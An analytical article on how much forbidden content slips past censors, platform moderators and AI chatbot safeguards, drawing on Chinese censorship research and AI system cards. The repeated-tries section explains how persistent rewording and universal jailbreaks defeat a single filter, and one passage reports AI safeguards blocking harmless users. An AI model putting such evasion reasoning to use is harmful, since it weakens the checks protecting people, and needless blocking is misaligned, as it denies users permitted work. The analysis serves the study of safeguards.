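# How much leakage is tolerated in content control by people and by machines

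## What a leakage rate is and who is being controlled

Content control means keeping forbidden material away from an audience. Governments do it through censorship, social media companies through moderation, schools and parents through filtering software, and AI companies through limits on what their chatbots write. All of them let some forbidden material through. A moderator approves a post that breaks the rules, a spam filter lets through an advertisement for pills, and a chatbot answers a question its maker meant it to refuse.

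In *What's an acceptable number of failures?* (2022), Eden describes teaching senior managers about AI and urging them above all to ask what failure rate is acceptable. Resnick, Hansen and Richardson (2004), in *Calculating Error Rates for Filtering Software*, distinguish two kinds of error: under-blocking, which lets forbidden content through, and over-blocking, which blocks innocent content. A controller can easily eliminate either one alone, by blocking everything or blocking nothing. The paper holds that appeals and quick corrections can make errors rarer or less harmful, but that some are inevitable. A controller therefore always accepts two error rates, even when only one gets attention.

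### Who checks and who writes

Human review is the oldest arrangement. People check what other people write, as when a censor reads a newspaper or a platform employee rules on a user's complaint. The writer is being controlled, but usually so is the reviewer, because an employer or a ministry audits the reviewer's decisions and may punish misses.

In machine filtering, a program checks what people write. The writer is still the one being controlled, so human review and machine filtering can be compared fairly if both check the same posts. However, the way the machine is scored can distort the comparison. *The Limitations of Automated Tools in Content Moderation*, from the Washington think tank New America, explains that most studies of language-processing tools define accuracy as agreement with human decisions. By that definition, a filter that copied its human reviewers perfectly would score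 100% while letting through every forbidden post they would have passed. The paper adds that error depends heavily on the subject. Tools for finding child abuse images or copyrighted works have large training collections and clear boundaries to work with, and their error rates are low enough for wide use. Tools for finding hate speech and extremism lack both the large collections and the clear boundaries.

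In output control, the newest arrangement, a company limits what its own machine writes. A user makes the request, but any forbidden text comes from the company's product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that family of models, lists several layers of control. OpenAI trains the models to give safe answers. For the two larger models, classifiers monitor internal activity on sensitive subjects and can stop an answer midway. Another system scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe text in real time, and further software looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Some of these layers closely resemble the filters that platforms run on people's posts, except that here the model writes the text.

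When we compare a human censor's misses with a chatbot's, both the checker and the writer therefore differ. If the chatbot turned out to face the stricter limit, we could not tell which difference was responsible.

### One million posts

Suppose people write 1,000,000 posts in a day, and 10,000 of them break the rules. A filter stops 9,500 of these and lets 500 through. Its *leakage rate* is 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. Engineers also call this the miss rate or the false negative rate. The 990,000 permissible posts don't enter the calculation.

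Suppose the filter also blocks 1% of the permissible posts, or 9,900 posts. That 1% is the *overblocking rate*, or false positive rate. *Precision* is the share of blocked posts that break a rule, here 9,500 out of 19,400, or 49%. Although the filter blocks only 1% of permissible posts, they make up more than half of what it blocks, because they far outnumber the posts that break a rule.

*Prevalence* is the share of published material that breaks the rules. After the blocking, 980,600 posts remain and 500 of them are forbidden, so the prevalence is about 0.05%. A reader who saw the 5% and the 0.05% in separate documents could easily think they described two very different filters.

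The next table keeps the filter exactly as it is and changes only what people write.

| Forbidden share of what people write | Leaks | Leakage rate | Wrongly blocked posts | Precision | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 5% | 9,500 | 83% | 0.27% |
| 1% | 500 | 5% | 9,900 | 49% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 5% | 9,990 | 9% | 0.005% |

Prevalence falls about fiftyfold from the top row to the bottom, while the leakage rate stays the same. When forbidden material is rare, prevalence is roughly the forbidden share multiplied by the leakage rate, so a platform can report lower prevalence because spammers left or because writers grew afraid. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If the forbidden share drops from 1% to 0.25% while the leakage rate doubles to 10%, prevalence still halves. Calculating leakage from prevalence requires knowing how much forbidden material people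 wrote, which outsiders seldom know.

Real filters show this effect on precision. Stark's *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering* reports results from the US government's 2005 and 2006 tests of pornography filters, which Stark designed, for the same products on different collections of web pages. Adult pages made up 1.1% of the pages in search engines' indexes and 14.1% of the results of the most popular searches. The strictest filter blocked between a fifth and a quarter of the clean pages in both collections. In the indexes, it blocked 22 or 23 clean pages for every adult page, compared with about 1.1 in the popular searches.

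Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, hides leakage more than any of these measures. A filter that blocked nothing in the million-post example would be 99% accurate. Virus Bulletin's *Measuring and marketing spam filter accuracy* (2005) gives a less extreme example, with 7,000 spam messages and about 3,000 legitimate ones. One filter catches all the spam but loses 73 legitimate messages, and another misses 70 spam messages but loses only 3 legitimate ones. Both are 99.27% accurate, though most people with a job would prefer the second.

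Even "underblocking" and "overblocking" are ambiguous, because each can be measured in two ways. A 2006 Brennan Center for Justice report on internet filters retells an example from Resnick and colleagues. Filter A blocks 99 acceptable sites and 99 bad ones, leaving one acceptable site open. Filter B blocks one acceptable site and one bad one, leaving 99 acceptable sites open. As a share of the sites each filter blocks, overblocking is 50% for both. As a share of all acceptable sites, it is 99% for filter A and 1% for filter B. Similarly, underblocking can mean the leaks divided by all bad sites, which is the leakage rate, or the leaks divided by all unblocked sites, which is a form of prevalence.

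### Posts, views and removals

The million-post example counts posts, but large platforms usually count views. *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (Facebook, 2019) defines prevalence as the share of all content views that fall on content that breaks Facebook's rules, and compares it to the concentration of a pollutant in air. By this measure, a post with a million views counts a million times as much as a post with one. If each of the 500 leaks gets ten views and an ordinary post gets a hundred, prevalence by views is about a tenth of prevalence by posts.

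Counting views also makes the speed of removal matter. Facebook lists four ways in which users come to see forbidden content: it is detected only after people have seen it, people see it while it waits for review, a reviewer or system makes a mistake, or nobody notices it. A post that the company deletes after an hour has contributed to prevalence, but it would not count as a leak if leakage included only posts that were never removed. Any leakage rate for a system that publishes first and deletes later therefore needs to specify a deadline for removal.

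Facebook (2021) reported in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97% before any user complained, up from 23.6% when the company began reporting the figure. This popular figure does not imply a leakage rate below 3%, because the denominator includes only removed content and so leaves out any hate speech that Facebook missed. The company acknowledged that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

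Prevalence has a weakness of its own, because somebody or something must decide which sampled posts break the rules. At the image-sharing platform Pinterest a large language model does this labelling. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work out how its mistakes distort the result:

measured prevalence = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

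Here θ is the true prevalence, r is the share of violations that the labeller recognises, and f is the share of permissible content that it wrongly marks as a violation. When true prevalence is 0.1%, an f of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. In the million-post example, with a true prevalence of 0.05%, an r of 90% and the same f, the measured prevalence would be about 0.145%, nearly three times the true figure. Dobi and colleagues solve the equation for θ to correct their estimate once f exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured prevalence. When violations are rare, a published prevalence may therefore reflect the labeller's errors as much as the filter's.

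### Ordinary traffic and chosen questions

A leakage rate also depends on which forbidden items are in the sample, even when nobody is trying to beat the filter. In Stark's tests, the default setting of the Norton filter missed 55% to 60% of adult pages in the search indexes, 42% of those among ordinary search results and 10% of those among the results of popular searches. The most likely explanation is that filter makers find heavily visited sites first. Which figure matters depends on whether the concern is what a child could find or what a child is likely to find.

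With chatbots the gap can be much wider, because laboratories deliberately pick questions that cause trouble. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5, a 2025 model, that recent models performed almost perfectly on its older standard test of forbidden requests. The test no longer showed differences between models, so the company built a harder one. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it built the harder set around cases where existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

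In the extreme case, a test would contain only questions that the current model had answered wrongly. The model's recorded failure rate would then be 100%, however often it fails in use. If some of those failures were due to chance, the same model would appear to improve when tested again. Such a test is useful for ranking models tested together, but its failure rate cannot be compared with a platform's miss rate on everyday posts.

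OpenAI also published a forecast that, in ordinary traffic, GPT-5.6 Sol (the largest of the new models) would violate the harassment policy 8.6 times per 100,000 conversation turns. To make the forecast, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, from users who allow such use of their data, had Sol write a new last reply to each, and graded the replies automatically. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating the previous model, the simulated and actual rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2.

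This is a prevalence, since the denominator is all turns and most turns ask for nothing forbidden. The *answer rate*, meaning the share of questions a model should refuse that it answers, can't be worked out from the prevalence alone. OpenAI's forecast for forbidden sexual content was 0.07% of turns. If violations arose only from turns that asked for such content, the model would be answering 70% of those requests if they made up one turn in a thousand, and 3.5% if they made up one in fifty. The Pinterest arithmetic also applies. A grader that wrongly marked one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce more false harassment violations than the whole forecast, and OpenAI concedes that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

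Which kind of test matters more depends on the harm. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the shift towards production traffic, arguing that tricking a model into a few hateful statements matters little while hateful output stays rare in practice. That seems right for insults but wrong for instructions that could help someone make a weapon. There the whole concern is a single determined user, and an average over millions of ordinary requests is a poor measure of that risk.

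### What a number can prove about acceptance

All the rates so far are *achieved rates*, meaning failure rates that somebody measured or forecast. An achieved rate alone is not evidence that the controller accepts it, because the controller may be unaware of it or may be trying hard to reduce it.

A *stated tolerance* is a limit written into a law, standard, contract or company policy. For example, a Chinese standard requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of forbidden test questions and at most 5% of harmless ones. Such a limit is the most direct evidence of what a rule-maker will accept, but it covers only the test that the rule describes, and enforcement may be looser or tighter than the text. Some limits apply to measurement error rather than to the amount of forbidden content. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest starts publishing a prevalence metric internally only when the language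 model's labels fall within set bounds of human ones. Those bounds don't show how much forbidden content Pinterest tolerates, and the company keeps its prevalence levels for sensitive policies confidential.

A *revealed tolerance* is inferred from the failure rate that a controller leaves in place. The inference requires that the controller knew the rate and had a workable way to lower it. The release of GPT-5.6 comes close to meeting both conditions. The forecast rate of forbidden sexual content was 0.07%, up from 0.05% for the previous model, a statistically significant rise by OpenAI's own test. OpenAI judged that the model "meets our safety bar in this area" and released it, without giving a number for the bar. It therefore accepted about 70 such replies per 100,000 turns from the model itself, before counting what its other safeguards might stop. Its tolerance is at least that high,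 but outsiders cannot tell whether it would have held the model back at 0.1% or at 1%.

The floor holds only for that subject. In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI chose more overblocking in the same release to reduce leakage. It reports that its safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, and admits that they get in the way of harmless users.

How much leakage is accepted also depends on the alternative. The Child Online Protection Act, a US law of 1998, required commercial pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and the government used Stark's filter tests as part of its defence of the law. It had to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that fought the law, reported in 2007 that Judge Lowell Reed read the government's own study as showing that all but the worst filters would protect children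 far better than the Act. Some of those filters missed more than half of the adult pages in a search index. The judge was comparing them with a law he expected to do worse, so the ruling is poor evidence for any general limit on leakage.

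## Why a controller accepts leaks: models of cost, deterrence and repetition

The simplest reason to accept leaks is that to prevent more of them, a controller must block more innocent material or pay for more checking. At some point, preventing another leak is not worth doing either. Political scientists who study China have suggested that a government may also lose little from leaks if forbidden material stays hard to find, and that it may even learn something useful from criticism it lets through.

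### The cost threshold

Suppose a filter estimates that a post has probability p of being forbidden. Let C_f be the cost of a wrong block and C_m the cost of a miss, and suppose that right decisions cost nothing. Blocking does harm only if the post is permissible, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f. Letting the post through does harm only if it is forbidden, so the expected cost is p × C_m. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

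(1 − p) × C_f < p × C_m

which rearranges to

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If missing a forbidden post is nine times as bad as blocking an innocent one, the controller should block any post whose chance of being forbidden is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. It should therefore block a post that is 85% likely to be innocent. If the ratio is reversed, the threshold rises to 90%, and the controller should let through a post that is 85% likely to be forbidden. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general rule and gives the example of a bank that rationally refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

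The threshold should depend only on how bad a miss is relative to a wrong block. If a company finds both kinds of error twice as embarrassing when a machine makes them as when a person does, it should keep the same threshold for the machine.

The threshold is not a leakage rate. In the earlier example of a day with 1,000,000 posts, 10,000 of them forbidden, suppose a filter can sort all the posts into three groups.

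| Group | Posts | Chance that a post is forbidden | Forbidden posts | Permissible posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8,000 | 95% | 7,600 | 400 |
| Doubtful | 4,000 | 40% | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Ordinary | 988,000 | 0.08% | 800 | 987,200 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the controller blocks the suspicious and doubtful posts, and the leakage rate is 8%. With a threshold of 0.9, the controller blocks only the suspicious posts, and the leakage rate is 24%. The 0.1 threshold treats a miss as nine times as bad as a wrong block, but it still leaves 800 forbidden posts up, because this filter can catch them only by blocking everything. Blocking everything would make sense only if a miss were more than 1,234 times as bad as a wrong block.

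A filter that sorted posts better would leak less even if the costs stayed the same. So if a machine leaks less than the human reviewers it replaced, this doesn't show that anyone became stricter.

Cheap checking has a similar effect. Suppose a wrong block costs 1, a miss costs 9, and the controller can buy a second look that is always right. At a price of 0.5, the second look is worth buying for doubtful posts, where blocking has an expected cost of 0.6, but not for ordinary posts, where doing nothing has an expected cost of about 0.007. If the price fell below 0.007, the controller should check every post. Human review will rarely be that cheap, but a program might be. Automation can therefore lower the leakage a controller accepts, even if the controller minds each leak as much as before.

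The threshold also varies by item. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains the bank $20. If the bank approves a payment, it earns 2% of the amount when the payment is legitimate and loses the whole amount when it is fraudulent. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2%.

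*Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao, 2018) reports a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals. It found that Chinese censors tend to tolerate criticism of the government's performance, such as failures in public services, and to block challenges to the Communist Party's leading role. Criticism that combined the two was far more likely to be censored than criticism of performance alone. A single leakage rate for "political content" would average over these very different tolerances.

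### Incomplete blocking as a tax

The cost rule takes the cost of a miss as given. The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that in China this cost depends largely on how much effort people will make to find what the government wants hidden. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Roberts 2017) divides Chinese censorship into fear, friction and flooding.

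Fear is the threat of punishment, which the government directs mainly at prominent people such as journalists and activists. Friction makes information slower, more expensive or more awkward to reach. The Great Firewall, the classic example, blocks selected foreign websites. People can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer abroad, but this takes time and money. Deleting some of the posts about an event also creates friction. Flooding means publishing distracting material. Roberts estimates that government workers write about 448 million such posts a year.

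Friction and flooding make information harder to get without blocking it completely. The government doesn't need to stop everyone, because most people have only a mild interest in politics and will turn to something easier to find. On this account, a forbidden post that stays up does little harm if few people find it, so the government has little reason to remove the last few.

Survey evidence fits this well. Only 3% to 5% of urban residents reported using a VPN, and only half of urban internet users knew the Firewall existed. Many who knew they could get around it but didn't said they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much bother, and very few mentioned fear. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, compared Twitter use in mainland China, where the Firewall blocked the site, with use in Hong Kong, where it did not. They estimated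 that 0.026% of mainland internet users tweeted on a given day in 2014, against 1.7% in Hong Kong, a rate about 65 times as high. The estimate is rough because it relies on the small minority of users who attach a location to their posts, but no plausible correction would remove a gap of that size.

Google's decline in China shows that a block can be effective even when many requests get through. In 2010 the company stopped censoring its Chinese search results. Roberts (2014), in *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*, reports that the government then throttled Google's services, so that only about 25% of requests to its email service and social network succeeded. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3% in 2013. A large Chinese telecom company also contributed to the decline by dropping Google search from its platform, and some observers thought that Google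 was already losing to its Chinese rival Baidu. Still, most of the young Gmail users Roberts interviewed in the summer of 2010 had switched to Chinese services, and many didn't know that the government was causing the slow speeds.

Weekend staffing on Chinese platforms provides better causal evidence. The platforms have fewer moderators at weekends, so sensitive posts stay up longer. Roberts's book *Censored* (2018) finds that online discussion of sensitive events lasts longer when the events happen at a weekend. Roberts's earlier dissertation tested this on 120 self-immolations, mostly protests over Tibet, between 2011 and 2013. Protesters might choose which day to act, but they are unlikely to base that choice on a website's staffing, so slower deletion probably explains the longer discussion.

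Roberts also found that visible censorship can backfire. *Censored* compares pairs of similar users who wrote similar posts, where censors removed only one user's post. The users who lost a post were more likely to keep writing about the topic and to complain about censorship. In another experiment, people who saw a block page when they tried to read an article were more likely to keep reading about its subject, and afterwards supported internet regulation less.

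These results affect the cost rule, which left out any harm from a correct block. If each correct block causes resentment worth C_b, the threshold becomes C_f / (C_f + C_m − C_b). With C_f = 1 for a wrong block, C_m = 9 for a miss and C_b = 4, the threshold rises from 0.1 to about 0.17. A controller who expects resentment should let more through or hide the blocking.

### When people go looking

Friction is less effective when people badly want what is hidden. On 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked the photo-sharing service Instagram. In Hobbs and Roberts's sample, the average number of people posting from mainland China each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. The block deterred almost half of the users, as friction is meant to, but 53% kept posting even though few people in China had ever used a VPN.

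People who got VPNs to keep using Instagram could also reach everything else the Firewall blocked. Many joined Twitter and Facebook, and some began following Chinese activists and reading blocked political pages on Wikipedia. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. They attribute it to habit and argue that it can occur without anger at the censorship. They expect it to be strongest when a block is sudden and the service is hard to replace. That may partly explain the contrast with Google, whose users could easily switch to a Chinese search engine.

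Crises increase demand in a similar way. VPN use rose in the days after the 2015 chemical explosion in Tianjin, and *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found another rise during the pandemic. Margaret Roberts called this the "Achilles heel of friction" in a talk reported in Stanford REAP's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. A leakage rate that does no damage in an ordinary week may be dangerous during a disaster, when many more people are searching. Friction and flooding in China appear to increase around protests and crises, so a measurement from a quiet month is a poor guide to what the government will accept in a crisis.

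Roberts's account explains why a government might tolerate leaks, and *Segment and Rule* (Heo and Zerbini, 2026) shows how it might prefer them. In the paper's simplest example, a leader wants as many citizens as possible to comply. Conditions are good or bad with equal probability, and a foreign news source reveals which. Supporters comply unless they learn that conditions are bad, and opponents refuse unless they learn that conditions are good.

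Suppose half of the citizens are supporters. If nobody sees the foreign source, only the supporters comply, so compliance is 50%. If everybody sees it, all comply when conditions are good and none when they are bad, so compliance again averages 50%. A low barrier that only opponents bother to cross raises the average to 75%, because supporters always comply and opponents comply half of the time.

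The result depends on who crosses the firewall. In the example, opponents enjoy foreign content for its own sake more than others do. When opposition and that enjoyment are unrelated, the leader does best to keep everyone out. Heo and Zerbini argue that technical or economic limits can't be the only reason firewalls are porous. If they were, the strongest opponents would gain too little information to bother with a VPN, yet surveys suggest that some of them use one. This is fairly weak evidence that leaks are intentional, because opponents who simply like foreign films could also cross a firewall that leaked for purely economic reasons.

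### Learning from criticism

*China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2014) gives a different reason to let material through: investigative journalists can expose corrupt or incompetent local officials whom a central government can't easily detect. However, if reports reveal widespread discontent, citizens may realise that a revolt would find support. In Lorentzen's formal model, the regime's best policy under some conditions is to permit reporting on lower-level officials and adjust the amount to the level of social tension. The regime then gets many of the benefits of a free press without the risk of overthrow.

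For example, suppose a government with 1,000 districts allows at most 100 critical reports a year. In a good year, 60 districts have serious grievances and journalists report all 60. In a bad year, 400 have them, but the censors stop the reporting at 100. Readers who see 100 reports know that things are fairly bad, but can't tell whether 150 districts are in trouble or 400. Local officials still have reason to behave, because even in the bad year a failing district has a one in four chance of exposure.

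In this example, the share of critical reports that gets through falls from 100% to 25% as conditions worsen, although the policy stays the same. An outsider who measured only the good year would wrongly conclude that the censors were lax or incompetent, and would also be wrong to call the reports leaks, because the government wanted them published. Studies that infer tolerance from what stays online can easily confuse reports the government permitted with reports the censors failed to stop.

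Under the cost rule, useful information lowers the net cost of a miss. If a report is worth more to the government than the harm it does, that cost is negative, and the government should never block the report, however certain it is that the report is critical. Roberts makes a similar point about China in *Molly Roberts on Censored*, an interview with Chen (2020). Local governments there have a lot of power, so the central government needs accurate reports from below, and it doesn't get them when people are too frightened to complain.

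Lorentzen adds that a regime may give journalists less freedom when more information escapes its control altogether, for instance through the internet. A low tolerance for leaks in newspapers may therefore partly be a response to a high leakage rate online.

### Leaks that nobody chose

These explanations assume that the censor chooses how much to let through. The rival view is that the government would like to block more but can't, because there are too many posts, too few censors, and writers who keep inventing new wordings. If so, leaks result from limited capacity, and it is a mistake to call them tolerated.

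The weekend effect supports both this view and Roberts's. It shows that deletions dampen discussion, but also that staffing determines how quickly they happen, and there is no obvious strategic reason to allow more open discussion at weekends. The cost rule can reconcile the two views if weekend staff are expensive, but then it is difficult to tell from outside whether a controller can't delete posts faster or won't pay to do so.

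Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, attributes leaks mainly to the state's delegation of most censorship to private social media companies, whose interests differ from its own, rather than to strategy or incapacity. Censorship logs from Weibo, the Chinese counterpart of Twitter, hint at a struggle to satisfy the government while keeping users active, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists, quoted in China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News*. The censorship team then had about 150 members. A former employee described very vague orders and said that even the Ministry of Agriculture could demand removals.

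The three groups of posts in the table show how much different interests could affect leakage. Suppose the state regards a miss as nine times as bad as a wrong block, so its threshold is 0.1. The company loses users when it blocks too much and bears only part of the harm from a miss, so it regards the two errors as equally bad and sets its threshold at 0.5. It then lets the doubtful posts through, and the leakage rate is 24% instead of the 8% the state wanted. A government can narrow this gap by, for example, penalizing website staff. While the gap remains, the leakage rate reflects the company's tolerance, and we can infer only that the state's tolerance is no higher.

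### Repeated tries

So far each item has passed the filter once. A determined person can try again. If each try has probability p of getting through, and the tries are independent, then all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 5% and n = 20, this is about 64%.

| Leakage rate per try | 20 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
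| 5% | 64% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

A controller would need a leakage rate of about 0.26% per try to keep the chance of any leak in 20 tries down to 5%. The effort to reach that rate makes more sense for weapon instructions, where one leak may do all the damage, than for insults, where 20 tries at a 5% leakage rate produce one visible insult on average.

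When people can try repeatedly, deterrence also depends on the consequences of each failure. At a leakage rate of 5%, a person needs 20 tries on average to get one item through. Few people will try that many times if each failure loses them an account or risks arrest, but if it only means ten seconds of rewording, 20 tries take a little over three minutes. The same leakage rate can therefore deter people strongly on a policed social network and hardly at all on a chatbot that lets users retry freely. Controllers can respond by limiting the number of tries, for example by suspending accounts, without improving the filter.

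Real tries are seldom independent. A filter that always treats the same text the same way will block the hundredth copy of a post if it blocked the first. Success rates may also differ between requests. If half of all forbidden questions never succeed and the other half succeed 10% of the time, the average is still 5%, but the chance that a randomly chosen question succeeds within 20 tries is 44% instead of 64%. The chance of success can also rise as people learn from their failures, or fall if controllers notice a series of attempts and intervene. The formula is therefore a reference point, and a serious test has to let the attacker adapt.

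### One hundred reviewers and one program

The most important reason that misses can fail to be independent is who does the checking. Suppose one platform employs 100 reviewers who each miss 5% of forbidden posts but have different blind spots, while another uses copies of one program that also misses 5%. A forbidden post sent to either platform has a 5% chance of getting through.

Suppose someone sends 1,000 copies of one forbidden post. The first platform assigns the copies to reviewers at random, and on average about 50 get through because roughly five of the reviewers would miss that post. On the second platform, there is a 95% chance that no copies get through and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do, so the average over many different posts is also 50.

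A person who searches for a wording that the program misses will find one after 20 tries on average. Every copy of it then succeeds, so 1,000 leaks require about 1,020 submissions. Getting one copy past the reviewers barely helps the next one get through, so 1,000 leaks require about 20,000 submissions. Whoever finds the program's gap can also share it with strangers. AI companies worry especially about a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many different forbidden questions.

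A second check also helps less when it misses the same things as the first. If two checkers each miss 5% of violations and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of violations get past both. If the second checker is a copy of the first, 5% still get through because both miss the same ones.

The contrast is weaker in practice. Human reviewers work from the same rulebook and may all fail to recognise the same new slang. Many chatbots vary their answers at random, and a company can combine several different filters. Once somebody reports a gap, the program is also easier to fix, because its owner can correct every copy at once, while 100 reviewers would need retraining. The total damage depends on both how often the program errs and how long each gap stays open.

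### Predictions for people and machines

Under the cost rule, replacing a human checker with a program should not change the threshold, because a leaked post does the same harm whoever missed it. Leakage should fall only where the program is more accurate or cheaper. If a controller demands fewer misses from a program than from equally skilled and equally cheap reviewers of the same posts, the program's misses must do the controller more harm, relative to wrong blocks, than the reviewers' misses do. This could happen if the public judges machine errors more harshly. When the machine also writes the content, the company may be legally responsible for it in a way that it is not for its users' posts.

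In Roberts's theory, the amount of leakage a government can tolerate depends on how much effort it takes to find forbidden material. A government could leave forbidden posts scattered around a large platform as long as they were hard to find, whether people or programs did the filtering. A chatbot that answers on request removes that effort. If the theory extends to chatbots, the government would probably accept far less leakage in their answers than in users' posts, and would tighten control of both during a crisis.

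Under Lorentzen's model, censors should continue to tolerate citizens' complaints about local officials even when machines could cheaply remove them, because the complaints give the central government new information. A chatbot's paragraph about official corruption does not, so censors have no similar reason to tolerate it. The capacity view implies that leakage declines on every subject as filtering becomes cheaper, including complaints about local officials. If Miller is right, leakage declines only as far as companies find it profitable to reduce it or penalties force them to.

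Repetition and shared blind spots are a reason to limit machines more strictly than people, but only where one success does great harm or where people can easily reuse a gap. For weapon instructions, an AI laboratory should care more about how much effort it takes to find a reusable attack than about the average share of questions its model answers.

Several of these theories imply stricter limits on a machine that writes than on people, so a chatbot's low answer rate would not by itself show which theory is right. Comparing the topics that a censor lets people and chatbots discuss would help more. If a censor lets citizens complain about a mayor but makes a chatbot refuse the topic, that fits Lorentzen's model much better than it fits a simple shortage of capacity.

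## What gets through on Chinese social media: field experiments, deletion tracking and leaked orders

In 2013 a research team opened accounts on 100 Chinese social media sites, submitted 1,200 posts and recorded which ones the public could read. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, describe it as the first large experiment on censorship in the country. Earlier studies had followed posts already online, so they missed everything that a site stopped before publication. Because this team wrote the posts itself, it knew how many had been submitted.

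The sample included 97 leading blogging sites, which carried 87% of the country's blog posts, and the three biggest microblogs. The government ran 20 of the 100 sites, state-owned enterprises 25 and private firms 55.

The experiment tested the theory that censors removed criticism of the state against the theory that they removed posts about *collective action events*, whichever side the writer took. The paper counts an event as collective action if it involves protests or organised crowds offline, people who have organised them before, or nationalist feeling of a kind that has led to protests. Four such events occurred during the study: the funeral of a Tibetan woman who had burned herself to death, a village riot over farmland taken for a golf course, a new album by the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, and a clash in Xinjiang in which 24 people died.

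Native speakers wrote posts for and against the government about these events and ordinary policy news, such as fines for driving through yellow lights. They used the same keywords in both groups, and the posts were randomly assigned to accounts. Half of the 1,200 posts were about policy news, 400 were about the four events, and 200 were about borderline cases, such as a protest held mainly online.

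Of the 100 sites, 66 held at least some posts for review before publishing them. Across all sites, 40% of the team's submissions went into review, and 63% of those were never published. This means about a quarter of all submissions never appeared, and another 15% appeared late. Censors could also delete posts that had gone straight online, usually within about a day.

Writing about a collective action event instead of policy news raised the chance of censorship by 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether a post supported or criticised the government made no consistent difference.

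Almost none of the effect passed through the automated stage (an estimated 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 1.6). If software held 40 of every 100 posts about a riot and the same share of posts about traffic fines, for example, it would stop many posts but wouldn't explain why riot posts disappear more often.

### A poor filter and the people who corrected it

King and colleagues compared the posts that sites held with those they published at once to work out which words probably triggered a review. The list included "demonstration" and "go on the streets", but also "government", "law" and "China". Among posts about a new anti-corruption policy, sites held more of those that praised the government, because those posts used the word "corruption" more often.

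Censors then read the held posts and released more than a third of them. They also checked the posts that had gone straight online. Whether a post was about a protest strongly affected its final outcome but hardly affected whether the software held it. The paper concludes that people were correcting the filter's mistakes.

The censors probably didn't correct all of the software's mistakes. About 300 of the posts it held never appeared. Suppose it held about 240 posts from each half of the experiment. Even if the censors rejected all 240 posts about protests and borderline cases, they must also have rejected about 60 about ordinary policy news, a tenth of all the policy posts. They seem to have been better at catching protest posts than at releasing harmless ones.

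The main result is a difference between two rates, so it doesn't give the leakage rate. If 30% of policy posts disappeared, for example, then 50% to 70% of protest posts did, and the other 30% to 50% got through.

Government sites held the largest share of posts for review, followed by sites run by state-owned enterprises and then private sites. King and colleagues, drawing on interviews and other qualitative evidence, attribute this to differences in penalties. An employee of a government site who failed to stop a protest from spreading could be fired immediately. The government usually couldn't fire a private site's employees directly. It could close the whole site, but more often it put pressure on the managers. Private sites also wanted to publish as much as possible to attract users.

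The cost rule predicts this when the person who decides also bears the consequences of a miss, and it would explain why the government sites accepted such a crude filter. However, the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence on topics, because the team couldn't assign owners at random and the sites also differed in their software and users.

The team also set up a website, closed to the public, and asked its software supplier how to satisfy the authorities. The software reviewed nothing by default, but the site's owner could choose to hold posts by keyword, user, internet address or time of day. The supplier advised hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users, and the researchers used this ratio to estimate that Chinese companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors in total. The government let sites choose almost any method, provided that human censors produced the result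 it wanted in the end.

### Criticism that the censors left alone

The experiment followed a much larger observational study by the same researchers, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013). They downloaded posts from 1,382 websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could reach them, and then checked repeatedly to see which had been deleted. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of 127,283.

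Censors removed about 13% of posts overall. They removed 24% of posts on topics that the researchers had rated as highly sensitive and 16% on topics rated as harmless, such as a video game. Whether a burst of discussion concerned collective action predicted deletion much better than the topic's sensitivity did. In three clear cases (the arrest of Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in Fuzhou by a man angry about the demolition of housing), censors deleted about 80% of posts that took a side, whether for or against the state. In three policy controversies, including one over the one-child policy, they deleted about 10%.

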